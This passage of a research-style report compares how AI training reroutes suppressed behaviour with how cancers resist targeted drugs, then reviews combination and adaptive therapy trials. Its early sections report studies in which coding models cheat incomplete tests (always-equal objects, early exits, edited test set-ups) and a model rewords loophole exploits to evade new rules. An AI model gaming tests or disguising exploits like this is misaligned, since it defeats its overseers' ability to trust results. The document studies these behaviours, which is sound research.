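Parts of a network can also compensate for one another immediately, with no change to the weights. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might make it less dependent on any one part.

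*Copy Suppression* (2023) traces some of this self-repair to particular attention heads in GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Three heads normally copy "Mary" to the output. When researchers removed their contribution, two later heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. Those two heads normally lower the probability of words that earlier parts of the model favour. Because the earlier parts now favoured "Mary" less, the two heads suppressed it less, and the name kept more of its probability.

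*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds self-repair for many attention heads in later layers, but the other components usually replace only part of what a removed head contributed. For example, if a head adds 1.0 to the score of the right word and removing it lowers the score by 0.6, the rest of the network has made up 0.4.

Self-repair needs no weight updates, so it would appear in the first answer after a suppression. In BLOCK-EM, misalignment stayed low during the first pass and rose as training continued, which suggests that the rise came from learning. Self-repair could still aid that learning, because training could strengthen a component that already compensates a little. However, the self-repair experiments tested ordinary text prediction, not harmful behaviour.

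### Closing one reward exploit

Reinforcement learning allows a cleaner test, because a trainer can close one exploit (a way to earn reward without doing the task) and count how often the model uses the others. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems, with an incomplete set of tests as the reward. The model could cheat in three ways: return an object that evaluates as equal to any answer, end the program before a test could fail, or change the test set-up. They identified cheating with a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward.

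After about 180 training steps, the model cheated in roughly 40% of its answers. The researchers then copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward. In three copies, they closed two of the exploits and left the third open. The table shows the results 60 steps later.

| Exploit left open | Share of answers that used it |
|---|---|
| Object that equals any answer | 61% |
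| Changed test set-up | 54% |
| Early exit | 49% |

The open exploit made up 85% to 91% of all cheating in each copy. Each of these rates is higher than the combined 40% for all three exploits when the copies split.

Cheating was already increasing, so the right comparison is with continued training in which all three exploits stayed open. Total cheating in that run levelled off at about 65%. If each cheating answer used only one exploit, the three rates added up to at most about 65%, so at least two of the exploits must have been less common in that run than when each was the only one left open. Beigi and colleagues call their result selective rerouting, and by this reasoning it meets the strict definition for at least two of the three exploits.

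The researchers also asked the model about fixed examples of cheating solutions. The model became better at explaining the open exploit 12 to 17 training steps before it started using that exploit more. This suggests that it first became better at recognising the exploit, although both changes could also result from the same training.

For another copy of the model, the researchers replaced the incomplete tests with complete ones, so cheating no longer worked. Cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, and the model wrote more correct programs. Yet for about 73% of the cheating examples, it could still identify that the solution was wrong, that the incomplete tests would accept it, and why. When the researchers restored the incomplete tests after 80 steps, the model returned to exploits it had already learned. Cheating reached 25% again within 22 steps, compared with 164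 the first time. All these exploits were planted in one kind of coding task, so the rates may not apply to other training.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied a longer series of patches. They built simulated versions of rules such as airline ticket conditions and drug patent law, and rewarded a model for plans that scored well under them. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the researchers added a written rule against it, and later plans that broke the rule earned nothing. In 32 simulations of real regulations as they stood before being amended, the model found 61% of the loopholes that the amendments later closed.

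Training in five of the simulations was extended from 10 rounds to 100. The model's best scores came early, but it kept finding loopholes to the end. Some of the later plans used the same trick, reworded to comply with the new rule. A patch can therefore change how an exploit looks without changing how it works. When that happens, an exploit that looks new isn't good evidence of a new internal route.

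The main experiments by Liu and colleagues included no reinforcement learning run without patches, so they don't show how much the patches increased other exploits. Two comparisons provide limited evidence. The same model found 43% of the historical loopholes when given the growing list of rules without weight updates, compared with 61% with training. Sampling many plans from the unchanged model without added rules found 54%, so the model could evidently produce many of the alternatives before any patch.

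Developers meet the same problem outside planned experiments. In early runs for *Maco-RL* (2026), coding models copied solutions from version histories, leftover build files and duplicate source folders. The developers removed all of these, so we don't know what would have happened if they had removed only one. Baker and colleagues also warned in 2025 that penalising what a model writes in its visible reasoning can hide a fault instead of removing it.

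### An incentive and an available alternative

The evidence suggests that suppressing one route can strengthen another if training still rewards the same outcome and the model can find another way to achieve it. The coding experiment is the clearest case. The model used the one remaining exploit more when it was left open, but hardly cheated at all when the complete tests removed the reward for cheating.

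Training can encourage a harmful behaviour without rewarding it directly. In BLOCK-EM, the training data did not require deception or power-seeking, but the internal changes behind those behaviours may also have made bad financial advice easier to learn. The model fitted its training data slightly less well under the penalty, which suggests that some pressure remained. This pressure had little effect over one pass through the data, but further passes gave the model time to strengthen other directions.

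The alternatives available to a model depend on the training method. In RL, an alternative is an exploit that already appears among the sampled answers. In supervised training, it is another change to the weights that improves the fit to the examples without triggering the penalty. If training can't easily find such a change, even a strong incentive may not be enough to produce a new route, which could explain why some unlearned models resisted relearning.

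Later training on unrelated tasks usually creates no comparable pressure to form a new route. If a suppressed behaviour returns after such training, it is more likely that the old mechanism survived than that a new route formed.

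## Combination therapy in cancer

Oncologists face a similar problem. A drug that blocks the signal driving a tumour may shrink it dramatically, but the tumour often grows back within months by other means. Their main remedy is to give several drugs at once. Some of these combinations cure patients, while others add little except side effects. Researchers have partly worked out why through trials and laboratory experiments.

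### How tumours escape a targeted drug

A targeted drug acts on a particular molecule that cancer cells depend on, whereas conventional chemotherapy damages dividing cells more generally. In *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013) note that most solid tumours become resistant to a targeted drug within a few months.

Some cells are usually resistant before treatment starts. By the time a tumour shows up on a scan, it has tens of millions of cells or more, and errors in copying DNA will have given a few of them a protective mutation. The drug kills the cells around them, and the resistant cells multiply. Ecologists call this competitive release. In adaptive therapy, doctors try to prevent it, and they aim to contain the tumour instead of eradicating it. A protective mutation can also arise during treatment, in a cell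 that divides before the drug kills it. A tumour that shrinks slowly leaves more time for this.

Cells can also escape without any mutation. Growth signals pass along chains of proteins, and when a drug blocks one protein, the cell may use a parallel chain or restart the same chain from higher up. *The Promising Connection Between Data Science and Evolutionary Theory in Oncology* (Goodman and Ashrafian, 2020) mentions several ways around drugs that inhibit the BRAF protein, including further changes to BRAF and survival signals from receptors on the cell surface. Most of a tumour's cells can switch signalling at once, so the tumour doesn't have to regrow from a few mutants.

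A cancer cell that was already resistant before treatment resembles a residual route in a language model, while signalling that increases because a drug blocked its usual path is closer to strict rerouting.

### BRAF and EGFR in colorectal cancer

BRAF is part of a signalling chain that makes cells grow. In 8% to 12% of metastatic colorectal cancers (those that have spread), a mutation called V600E keeps it switched on. BRAF inhibitors had already helped patients with melanoma, a skin cancer that often has the same mutation, but they did little for colorectal cancer when used alone, according to the review *EGFR Signaling in Colorectal Cancer*.

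The explanation involves EGFR, a cell-surface receptor that can activate the same chain. When the chain is active, it normally suppresses EGFR. A BRAF inhibitor makes the chain less active, so EGFR is no longer suppressed and restores the growth signal. Prahallad and colleagues found this in 2012 by silencing the genes for many signalling proteins in colorectal cancer cells to see which losses made a BRAF inhibitor work. Losing EGFR had a strong effect. Melanoma cells usually have little EGFR, which helps to explain why BRAF inhibitors work better on them.

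The BEACON trial tested whether blocking both BRAF and EGFR would help patients whose cancer had progressed after earlier treatment. One group received the BRAF inhibitor encorafenib and the EGFR-blocking antibody cetuximab. A second group also received binimetinib, which inhibits MEK, the next protein in the chain after BRAF.

| Treatment in BEACON | Tumours shrank substantially | Median survival |
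|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy and cetuximab | 2% | 5.4 months |
| Encorafenib and cetuximab | 20% | 8.4 months |
| Encorafenib, cetuximab and binimetinib | 26% | 9.0 months |

The control group also received cetuximab, so blocking EGFR without BRAF evidently achieved little. Adding a third drug against the same chain increased median survival by about two weeks. Blocking both proteins worked better than standard treatment, but *Encorafenib, cetuximab and chemotherapy in BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer* (Kopetz, Yoshino and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of only 4.2 months before the disease progressed or the patient died.

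The BREAKWATER trial tested encorafenib and cetuximab earlier, in patients with no previous treatment for metastatic disease, and added chemotherapy. The main comparison used the chemotherapy regimen mFOLFOX6, and its results are in *Encorafenib, Cetuximab, and mFOLFOX6 in BRAF-Mutated Colorectal Cancer* (2025). A smaller part of the trial, with 147 patients, used FOLFIRI instead. *A randomised study of encorafenib, cetuximab, and FOLFIRI versus FOLFIRI*, by Kopetz, Tabernero and colleagues, reports the latest results from this part, which run to January 2026. Patients in the control groups received chemotherapy, sometimes with bevacizumab, a drug that restricts a tumour's blood supply.

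| Result in BREAKWATER | Both drugs and mFOLFOX6 | Control | Both drugs and FOLFIRI | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours shrank substantially | 60.9% | 40.0% | 64.4% | 39.2% |
| Median time to progression or death | 12.8 months | 7.1 months | 15.2 months | 8.3 months |
| Median survival | 30.3 months | 15.1 months | Not yet reached | 20.3 months |
| Serious adverse events | 46.1% | 38.9% | 49.3% | 44.1% |

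Median survival doubled in the main comparison, and the FDA (2026), the US drug regulator, gave the treatment full approval in February. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from blocking the EGFR feedback, because the treated groups received two more drugs than the controls. BREAKWATER had a group that received encorafenib and cetuximab without chemotherapy, but the organisers stopped assigning patients to it after 158 had joined. Kopetz and colleagues say nobody knows exactly why adding the two drugs to chemotherapy works so well, but they suggest that the targeted drugs and the chemotherapy may kill different groups of cells within a tumour.

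A similar approach failed with KRAS, a protein just above BRAF in the chain. In the KRYSTAL-10 trial, patients with the KRAS G12C mutation received either ordinary chemotherapy or cetuximab with the KRAS inhibitor adagrasib. According to OncLive's *FDA Withdraws Indication for Adagrasib Plus Cetuximab* (2026), tumours shrank substantially in 47% of patients on the two targeted drugs and 16% on chemotherapy, but median survival was 21.6 months with the targeted drugs and 21.7 with chemotherapy. The FDA had provisionally approved the pair in 2024, mainly because tumours shrank in 34% of patients in a trial with no control group. It withdrew that approval in September 2026.

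KRYSTAL-10 shows that a combination can make many more tumours shrink without clearly helping patients live longer. It doesn't show that blocking EGFR was useless. The statistical uncertainty is wide enough to include a modest survival benefit, and the two drugs replaced chemotherapy, whereas BREAKWATER added the targeted drugs to it.

### Counting the cells that resist two drugs

Where resistance comes from rare mutations, simple arithmetic shows why a second drug might help. Suppose a tumour has 10⁹ cells and one cell in 10⁷ resists drug A. The expected number of resistant cells is

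10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ = 100

so drug A will probably fail by itself. Suppose drug B has the same rate of resistance but through different mutations. A cell then needs two separate mutations to survive both drugs, and the expected number of such cells is

10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁵

Only about one tumour in 100,000 would contain one. Now suppose that a single mutation, present in one cell in 10⁸, protects against both drugs:

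10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 10

This mutation is ten times rarer than resistance to either drug alone, but it makes cells resistant to both drugs a million times more common. The second drug reduces the number of resistant cells only from 100 to 10.

Cross-resistance occurs when a single change in a cell makes it resistant to several drugs. Some cells, for example, make large amounts of a pump (an ABC transporter) that expels many unrelated drugs. Bozic and colleagues also note that growth factors can protect cells from drugs that target very different pathways.

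This arithmetic doesn't apply to feedback like that between BRAF and EGFR. If nearly every cell can escape drug A by switching its signalling, the resistant fraction is close to 1, and multiplying by it barely changes the result. The second drug first has to block that switch.

### A fuller model

Bozic and colleagues built a model in which each cell divides, dies or mutates at random. They took its growth rates from scans of melanoma patients on a BRAF inhibitor, whose tumours had grown by about 1% a day before treatment and typically shrank by about 3% a day during it. In their standard case, cells divide at a rate of b = 0.14 per day and die at a rate of d = 0.13 per day. For each drug, 50 possible mutations confer resistance, and each occurs with probability u = 10⁻⁹ per cell division.

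When the tumour reaches M cells, the expected fraction with any particular mutation is

μ = (u / s) log(Ms), where s = 1 − d/b

Here s, the chance that a single cell's descendants never die out, is about 7%. When s is small, cells divide and die many times before the tumour reaches a given size, and every division is another chance to mutate. For a tumour of 10⁹ cells, μ is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

Let n₁ be the number of mutations that protect only against drug 1, n₂ the number that protect only against drug 2, and n₁₂ the number that protect against both. The expected number of cells that resist both drugs is then roughly

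M n₁ n₂ μ² if n₁₂ = 0

M n₁₂ μ if n₁₂ is 1 or more

With 10⁹ cells and 50 resistance mutations for each drug, the first formula gives 0.16 cells resistant to both drugs. If just one mutation confers resistance to both, the second formula gives about 250 such cells. About 12,700 cells would resist a single drug.

The average of 0.16 overstates the risk because resistance happens to arise early in a few tumours and leaves them with many resistant cells, while most tumours have none. Small groups of resistant cells also often die out by chance. Bozic and colleagues therefore calculated the chance of a cure separately. For a tumour of this size, treatment with both drugs fails about 0.1% of the time if there is no shared mutation and 74% of the time if there is one.

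They then measured all the visible metastases in 22 patients with pancreatic cancer, colorectal cancer or melanoma, and calculated how often treatment would fail to eradicate every tumour. The table shows four of these patients.

| Cancer cells in the patient | One drug | Two drugs, one shared mutation | Two drugs, no shared mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 100% | 100% | 28.3% |
| 5.4 × 10¹⁰ | 100% | 100% | 6.8% |
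| 1.6 × 10⁹ | 100% | 88.1% | 0.2% |
| 8.5 × 10⁸ | 100% | 67.7% | 0.1% |

The success of combination therapy depends partly on the amount of cancer, but more on whether a single mutation can protect the cancer against every drug used. If one mutation can protect against all three drugs, adding the third doesn't help much.

Doctors often give a second targeted drug only after the first has failed. In the model, this approach never eradicated a tumour of 10⁹ cells, with or without a shared mutation. Giving both drugs at once succeeded 99.9% of the time with no shared mutation and 26% of the time with one. Sequential treatment fails because the thousands of cells that resist the first drug survive it and regrow. By the time they form a tumour of 10⁹ cells again, thousands of them will also have acquired resistance to the second drug.

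These predictions depend on the model's assumptions. In the model, tumours grow exponentially, with no limits on space or nutrients, and the immune system plays no part. By default, resistant cells grow as fast as other cells. When Bozic and colleagues made each resistance mutation slow growth by 10%, the chance of a cure hardly changed if a shared mutation existed. Without one, the slower growth raised the success rate from 47% to 68% for very large tumours with rapidly dividing cells.

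### Different patients, different drugs

A combination can also do better than either drug in a trial even if no individual patient benefits from having both. Palmer and Sorger showed in 2017 that this could explain the success of many combinations, an idea known as independent drug action. Suppose drug A works in 30% of patients and drug B in 20%, and that response to one drug says nothing about response to the other. The share of patients who respond to at least one is

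1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%

Each patient does only as well as they would on the better of the two drugs alone. The combination is still useful because doctors often can't tell in advance which drug will work for whom. But a reliable test for choosing the right drug would give patients the same benefit with fewer side effects. If everyone who responds to drug B also responds to drug A, drug B adds nothing, and the combination works only in the 30% of patients who respond to drug A.

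Many laboratories look instead for synergy, where drugs together do more than their separate effects would predict. *Lessons learned from 20 years of preclinical testing in pediatric cancers* notes that clinical successes from well-documented synergy are rare, and that adding the drugs' separate effects together can largely explain recently approved combinations.

Differences in which drug works best for each patient can't explain why some combinations cure cancer, because single drugs almost never cure it. If no single available drug can eradicate a patient's cancer, a combination that does so must be doing more than giving that patient the best drug.

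### Low cross-resistance in R-CHOP

R-CHOP is one of the combinations that can cure cancer. It treats diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells, with the antibody rituximab (R), the chemotherapy drugs cyclophosphamide (C), doxorubicin (H) and vincristine (O), and the steroid prednisone (P). Adding rituximab to the older CHOP combination raised the cure rate in B-cell lymphomas from about 30% to 60%, according to *Monoclonal antibodies binding to different epitopes of CD20 differentially sensitize DLBCL*.

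Palmer, Chidley and Sorger (2019), in *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing*, tested two possible reasons for its success, synergy and low cross-resistance. For synergy, they measured how much of each drug it took to kill half the cells in a culture. If the drugs do this alone at doses A, B and so on, and together at smaller doses a, b and so on, the score is

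a/A + b/B + …

A score of 1 means the effects add up, and researchers usually require a score below 0.5 to call a combination synergistic. The five drugs together scored 0.80, 1.1 and 1.7 in three lymphoma cell lines, so there was no synergy. Some pairs interfered with each other. Vincristine kills cells as they divide, but cyclophosphamide and doxorubicin damage DNA, which can stop cells from starting to divide. *Ultrasensitive response explains the benefit of combination chemotherapy despite drug antagonism* attributes the combination's benefit to steep responses, in which a small increase in dose has a disproportionately large effect.

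To measure cross-resistance, Palmer and colleagues caused random mutations in lymphoma cells and gave a million of them unique DNA barcodes. They let the cells multiply, divided them among separate cultures and treated each culture with one drug. The barcodes showed which families of cells had survived which drugs. Between 2,000 and 13,000 families resisted each of R, C, H and O. Only 30 to 300 resisted any given pair, 1 to 10 resisted any given three, and none resisted all four.

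Some overlap would occur by chance even if the causes of resistance were unrelated. If 1% of a million families resist one drug and 0.5% another, about 50 should resist both. Palmer and colleagues used a scale on which 0 means only chance overlap and 1 means the greatest possible overlap. The average was 0.016 for the barcoded cells and 0.05 in further tests that turned individual genes up or down. Some causes of resistance were shared in those tests. One drug pump protected cells against doxorubicin and vincristine, though not cyclophosphamide, and four genes protected against all three when overactive.

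Low cross-resistance lets the drugs' effects multiply. Suppose a patient has 10¹⁰ lymphoma cells and each of the five drugs kills 99% of them. If the survivors overlap only by chance, the expected number left is

10¹⁰ × 0.01⁵ = 1

If the same 1% of a tumour's 10¹⁰ cells survived every drug, 10⁸ would remain. But a combination without synergy can come close to eradicating a cancer if each drug is effective on its own and the drugs don't all spare the same cells.

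These experiments fit the idea that R-CHOP cures because its drugs have low cross-resistance, but they don't prove it. Palmer and colleagues did not run the same tests on a combination that had failed in patients, which might have had equally low cross-resistance. They also worked with cells in culture, where the steroid slowed growth without killing cells and rituximab worked through only some of its killing mechanisms. Even R-CHOP leaves many patients uncured, perhaps because their cancers resist one or more of the drugs from the start.

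### Toxicity and the limits of adding drugs

The drugs in R-CHOP also have largely different side effects, so doctors can give each one at close to its maximum safe dose. If two drugs both damage the bone marrow, doctors might have to halve the dose of each. Where the drugs' effects on the cancer add up, two half doses may do no more than a full dose of one drug, though they could still help against cells that resist only one of them.

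Adding more drugs doesn't always improve a treatment. Before rituximab, doctors tried a seven-drug combination called ProMACE-CytaBOM, which did not improve survival over the four-drug CHOP. Palmer and colleagues suggest that some of the drugs may have been ineffective in many patients, had overlapping side effects that forced doctors to cut doses, or shared causes of resistance. In at least eight later trials, stronger chemotherapy or newer drugs generally failed to improve on R-CHOP, and some of these combinations caused more deaths from side effects.

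Even the successful combination in BREAKWATER was harder to tolerate than the control treatment. In the trial's first report, 61.0% of patients on both targeted drugs and mFOLFOX6 had to reduce the dose of at least one drug because of side effects, compared with 47.8% of the control group. In the same groups, 20.8% and 14.9% permanently stopped at least one drug. The large gain in survival makes the added side effects easier to accept than they would be for a combination that only shrank tumours.

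### Collateral sensitivity

Sometimes a change that protects a cell from one drug makes it more vulnerable to another. This is called collateral sensitivity, and it would be even better than low cross-resistance. If resistance to the two drugs has unrelated causes, a second drug that kills 99% of all cells also kills 99% of those that resist the first. With collateral sensitivity, it might kill 99.9% of them.

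R-CHOP doesn't seem to depend on resistance to one drug making cells more sensitive to another, since only 13 of the 778 genes that affected resistance to one of its drugs had this effect. Other laboratory work is more promising. Goodman and Ashrafian describe a study by Zhao and colleagues in which a form of leukaemia became sensitive to a second group of drugs while evolving resistance to the first. Doctors would have to catch the cancer at the right stage to exploit this sensitivity.

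Goodman and Ashrafian also cite a small trial that tried to create such a weakness. Antonia and colleagues gave 29 patients with small-cell lung cancer a vaccine against p53, a protein that is often abnormal in cancer cells, and then chemotherapy. Tumours responded to the chemotherapy in 67% of patients, compared with less than 5% in earlier groups treated without the vaccine. However, the trial had no control group of its own, and its patients may have differed from the earlier ones in other ways. Doctors still can't reliably predict how a particular tumour will evolve, which makes it hard to choose the second drug in advance.

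## Adaptive therapy in cancer

For most cancers that have spread, no available combination of drugs kills every cell, and many of the surviving cells are resistant. In adaptive therapy, doctors pause treatment while many drug-sensitive cells are still alive, so that those cells limit the growth of the resistant ones. A small prostate cancer trial had striking results, and randomised trials are now testing the idea.

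### Competitive release

The cells in a tumour compete for space, oxygen and nutrients. Before treatment, most of the cells are usually sensitive to the drug, and these sensitive cells use up resources that would otherwise go to the few resistant ones. The standard approach is to give the highest dose a patient can tolerate until the cancer starts growing again. This kills the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones with little competition.

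A drug that spares resistant cells would increase their share of the tumour even if cells didn't compete. In competitive release, the resistant cells also multiply faster than they did before treatment.

If doctors stop the drug early, the remaining sensitive cells can grow back. They may also outgrow the resistant cells if resistance slows growth, for example because resistant cells use energy to pump the drug out. The tumour would then return to its original size with most of its cells still sensitive, and the same drug should work again.

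### A model of one treatment cycle

Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, describe this competition with Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for species that need the same resources. If a tumour has x_S sensitive cells and x_R resistant ones, the two populations change at the rates

dx_S/dt = β r_S x_S [1 − (x_S + α_SR x_R) / K_S]

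dx_R/dt = β r_R x_R [1 − (x_R + α_RS x_S) / K_R]

Here r_S and r_R are the growth rates, which the researchers estimated at 1.56% and 0.91% a day, and β scales both. K_S and K_R are the carrying capacities, the largest population of each type that the tumour's surroundings can support. Without the drug, both are 10,000 in arbitrary units. The drug cuts K_S to 1,000 and leaves K_R unchanged.

The two α terms describe competition between sensitive and resistant cells. If α_RS is 6, each sensitive cell limits the growth of the resistant population as much as six resistant cells would. The researchers set α_SR, the effect of resistant cells on sensitive ones, to 1.

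A population grows when the value in its square brackets is positive and shrinks when it is negative. Suppose a tumour starts with 5,000 sensitive cells and 500 resistant ones. During treatment, the value for the sensitive cells is 1 − 5,500/1,000 = −4.5, so they die off quickly. When the tumour has shrunk by half, the doctor stops the drug. K_S returns to 10,000, the value rises to about 0.7, and the sensitive cells grow back. Once the tumour reaches its original size, the next cycle begins.

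What happens to the resistant cells depends on α_RS and how long the drug continues. The table shows the value of the bracketed term for the resistant cells, with their number held at 500 for simplicity.

| Sensitive cells | If α_RS is 2 | If α_RS is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (start of the cycle) | −0.05 | −2.05 |
| 2,250 (tumour has halved) | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| 500 (drug continues too long) | 0.85 | 0.65 |

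If α_RS is 2, the resistant cells grow while the sensitive population is low and barely change once it has recovered, so they gain a little with each cycle and eventually take over. If α_RS is 6, the resistant cells shrink throughout the cycle, provided the doctor stops the drug in time. In both cases, too much treatment leaves too few sensitive cells to keep the resistant ones from growing.

Before their trial, Zhang and colleagues assumed a value of about 2, and their simulations predicted that treatment would fail after 2 to 20 cycles. When they later fitted the model to patients' blood tests, they got about 6. With that value and perfect timing, the simulated resistant population nearly disappeared after three or four cycles, so treatment could in theory work indefinitely.

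However, the blood tests measured prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that indicates roughly how much prostate cancer there is in total, so they couldn't count the two populations separately. *A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy* (West, Adler and colleagues, 2023) points out that simple and complex models can fit PSA data about equally well. The near-disappearance of resistant cells is therefore a prediction of one model, not an observation.

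### Whether resistance must have a cost

Specialists disagree about whether adaptive therapy works only if resistance makes cancer cells less fit when the drug is absent. In the survey by West and colleagues, Fred Adler lists this loss of fitness among three characteristics on which success is thought to depend. Rob Noble, another contributor, cites theoretical work in which adaptive therapy outperforms higher doses even without the loss, though the loss usually increases the benefit.

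The equations support Noble's view. If resistance carries no fitness penalty, both types grow at the same rate and both α terms are 1. With 5,000 sensitive and 500 resistant cells, the value for the resistant population is 0.45. With no sensitive cells, it is 0.95. Keeping the sensitive cells therefore cuts the resistant cells' growth rate by about half, because they take up room. But the resistant population can't shrink unless the whole tumour exceeds its carrying capacity. Resistance can thus be delayed without a fitness penalty, but in this model only a competitive disadvantage for resistant cells (α_RS above 1) could reverse it in a tumour that still has room to grow.

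Resistant cancer cells are sometimes, but not always, less fit than sensitive cells when no drug is present. Noble describes a study in which cells resistant to one type of drug were less fit, both in the laboratory and in mice. In another, cells resistant to the lung cancer drug alectinib outcompeted the cells they came from even without the drug. Zhang and colleagues argue that resistant prostate cancer cells must be less fit without treatment, since they are in the minority beforehand. This is suggestive, but resistant cells could also be rare because their mutation arose recently.

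### The abiraterone trial

Most prostate cancers depend on testosterone and related hormones. Doctors treat advanced disease by lowering testosterone, but the cancer usually adapts, often by making its own testosterone. The drug abiraterone blocks an enzyme needed to make it. Zhang and colleagues tested abiraterone at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, in men whose cancer had spread and was growing despite low testosterone.

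Men could join once abiraterone had reduced their PSA by more than half. They then stopped taking it, had a PSA test every four to six weeks, and started again when their PSA returned to its original level. They repeated this cycle until scans showed the cancer progressing, or their general health declined, while they were taking the drug. The researchers compared 17 of these men with 16 others at the same centre who met the entry requirements but took abiraterone continuously.

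| Result | Adaptive | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time to progression on scans | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Alive at the time of the report | 7 | 0 |
| Still in the trial without progression | 4 | 0 |

The men on adaptive therapy took, on average, 54% as much abiraterone over time as those on continuous treatment. Their death rate was 0.41 times that of the continuous group (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.83). The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for survival, but an interval that wide usually corresponds to about 0.01. The difference is still unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is very uncertain.

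Four men were still cycling on and off treatment after 53 to 70 months, but most of the others had progressed. The researchers attribute this to overtreatment. The protocol required scans to confirm each response, so some men stayed on abiraterone for weeks or months after their PSA had halved, and in some it fell below 10% of its starting level. In simulations, stopping the drug as soon as PSA had halved controlled the cancer for longer. Stopping after a 20% fall worked better still, while waiting for an 80% fall made the drug fail sooner. Restarting the drug late did little harm in the simulations.

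This explanation fits the theory, but the researchers used the same patients to fit the model and to explain what had happened to them. A proper test would be to predict the outcomes of new patients in advance.

### Why the comparison can't settle the matter

The men were not randomly assigned to their treatments. Those who agree to frequent visits and an unusual schedule may be healthier than those who decline, or get better care for other problems. Either difference could help them live longer.

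The groups may also have been treated at different times. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017) wrote in an interim report, *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, that the comparison group included men treated before the trial opened, but the 2022 paper says the centre treated them while the trial was enrolling. If some were treated earlier, they may have had fewer options once abiraterone failed.

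With such small groups, even random assignment could leave a large imbalance. If 40% of patients had some unmeasured feature that shortens survival, the share with that feature would differ between the two groups by roughly 17 percentage points or more in about a third of trials this size.

The definition of progression also favoured adaptive therapy. If scans showed progression during a break, a man could restart abiraterone and, if the cancer responded, return to the cycle. Men on continuous treatment did not have this option because they were already taking the drug. This could explain part of the difference in time to progression, but not the difference in survival.

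The best-known criticism, Mistry's *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial* (2021), came before the full results. It responded to the interim report, which covered 11 patients on adaptive therapy and claimed a significant improvement. Mistry objected that the report gave no details of the 16 comparison patients and left out known predictors of survival on abiraterone, such as haemoglobin and the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase (LDH).

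The interim report also compared the 11 men with 546 patients from an earlier trial of continuous abiraterone. Mistry pointed out that the 11 had joined only after their PSA fell by more than half, whereas the 546 had entered their trial before taking the drug. The larger group therefore included people whom abiraterone never helped. Mistry concluded that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a well-run randomised trial showed otherwise.

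In *Response to Mistry*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) accepted that both comparison groups were imperfect and said they had raised the same questions themselves. They described the study as a pilot and published details of each patient. The adaptive and continuous treatment groups had similar sites of spread and similar average scores for how aggressive the cancer looked under a microscope (7.94 and 7.85). Their average PSA before abiraterone was 29.7 and 36.5 nanograms per millilitre, respectively. Every patient's haemoglobin was above 10, but doctors hadn't routinely measured LDH in the continuous group.

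The reply answers the complaint about missing details better than the complaint about the comparison. A test that finds no significant difference between groups of 17 and 16 people can easily miss an important one, and the LDH results can't be recovered. The 2022 results make chance a less likely explanation, but they come from the same non-randomised comparison.

Zhang and colleagues planned a randomised trial to confirm their findings, but dropped it because doctors had begun giving abiraterone earlier, while the cancer still responded to lower testosterone. They started a second trial in patients at that stage.

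### Adaptive therapy at an earlier stage

The second trial had no comparison group. *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* (Zhang, Gallaher and colleagues, 2022) reports on 16 men who took a testosterone-lowering drug together with abiraterone or a similar newer drug. Each man paused both drugs after his PSA had fallen by more than 75%.

When the cancer progressed, doctors used the patient's testosterone level to decide what to restart. If it had risen above 100 nanograms per decilitre, they restarted only the testosterone-lowering drug. Between 50 and 100, they began with only the newer drug, and below 50 they gave both. They stopped again once the PSA had halved.

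After 12 months, scans showed no progression in any of the 16 men, which met the trial's feasibility goal. By August 2022, after a median follow-up of 26 months, scans had shown progression in two men while they were on treatment, both at 28 months. Eight men had spent less than 40% of the time on treatment. Because the trial had no control group, these results can't show whether the breaks delayed resistance.

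These results also fit the theory less well than they might seem to. The researchers limited the first course of treatment so that many sensitive cells would survive, yet the median PSA fell about 99%, from 8.5 to 0.09 nanograms per millilitre. The eight men who needed the least treatment were among those with very low PSA, and the two who seemed to benefit most had no cancer visible on scans after the first course. Their long breaks from treatment are hard to attribute to a large surviving population of sensitive cells. Perhaps their tumours were just very sensitive to treatment.

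The same team argues that an earlier randomised trial, SWOG 9346, showed no benefit from breaks because the initial treatment left too few sensitive cells. Its patients had seven months of hormone treatment and could take a break only if their PSA fell below 4. Median survival was seven months longer with continuous treatment, and the results didn't rule out harm from breaks. In the team's simulations, seven months of treatment nearly wiped out the sensitive cells, after which breaks made no difference. This explanation may be right, but the second trial's much shorter first course also pushed PSA far below 4.

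### Randomised trials under way

ANZadapt is the most direct test of the abiraterone result. According to its entry in the Dutch trial register Onderzoek met mensen, *Phase II randomised controlled trial of patient-specific adaptive versus continuous Abiraterone* (2022), patients have an equal chance of receiving adaptive or continuous treatment with abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide. As in Florida, the adaptive group stops treatment when PSA falls by more than half and restarts when it returns to its original level. The main outcome is the time until treatment fails while the patient is taking the drug. The researchers will also compare survival, quality of life and cost.

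ANZUP, the cancer trials group that leads the trial, listed it as "in follow-up" on its *ANZadapt* page in August 2026, when no results had been published. The group set a target of 84 patients in Australia and New Zealand. *Adaptive cancer therapy* (Valcz, Gatenby and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of 168, including patients in the Netherlands. It also describes ACTOv, a British randomised trial that planned to enrol 80 women with ovarian cancer and adjust their chemotherapy according to the blood marker CA125. ACTOv was still running in September 2025.

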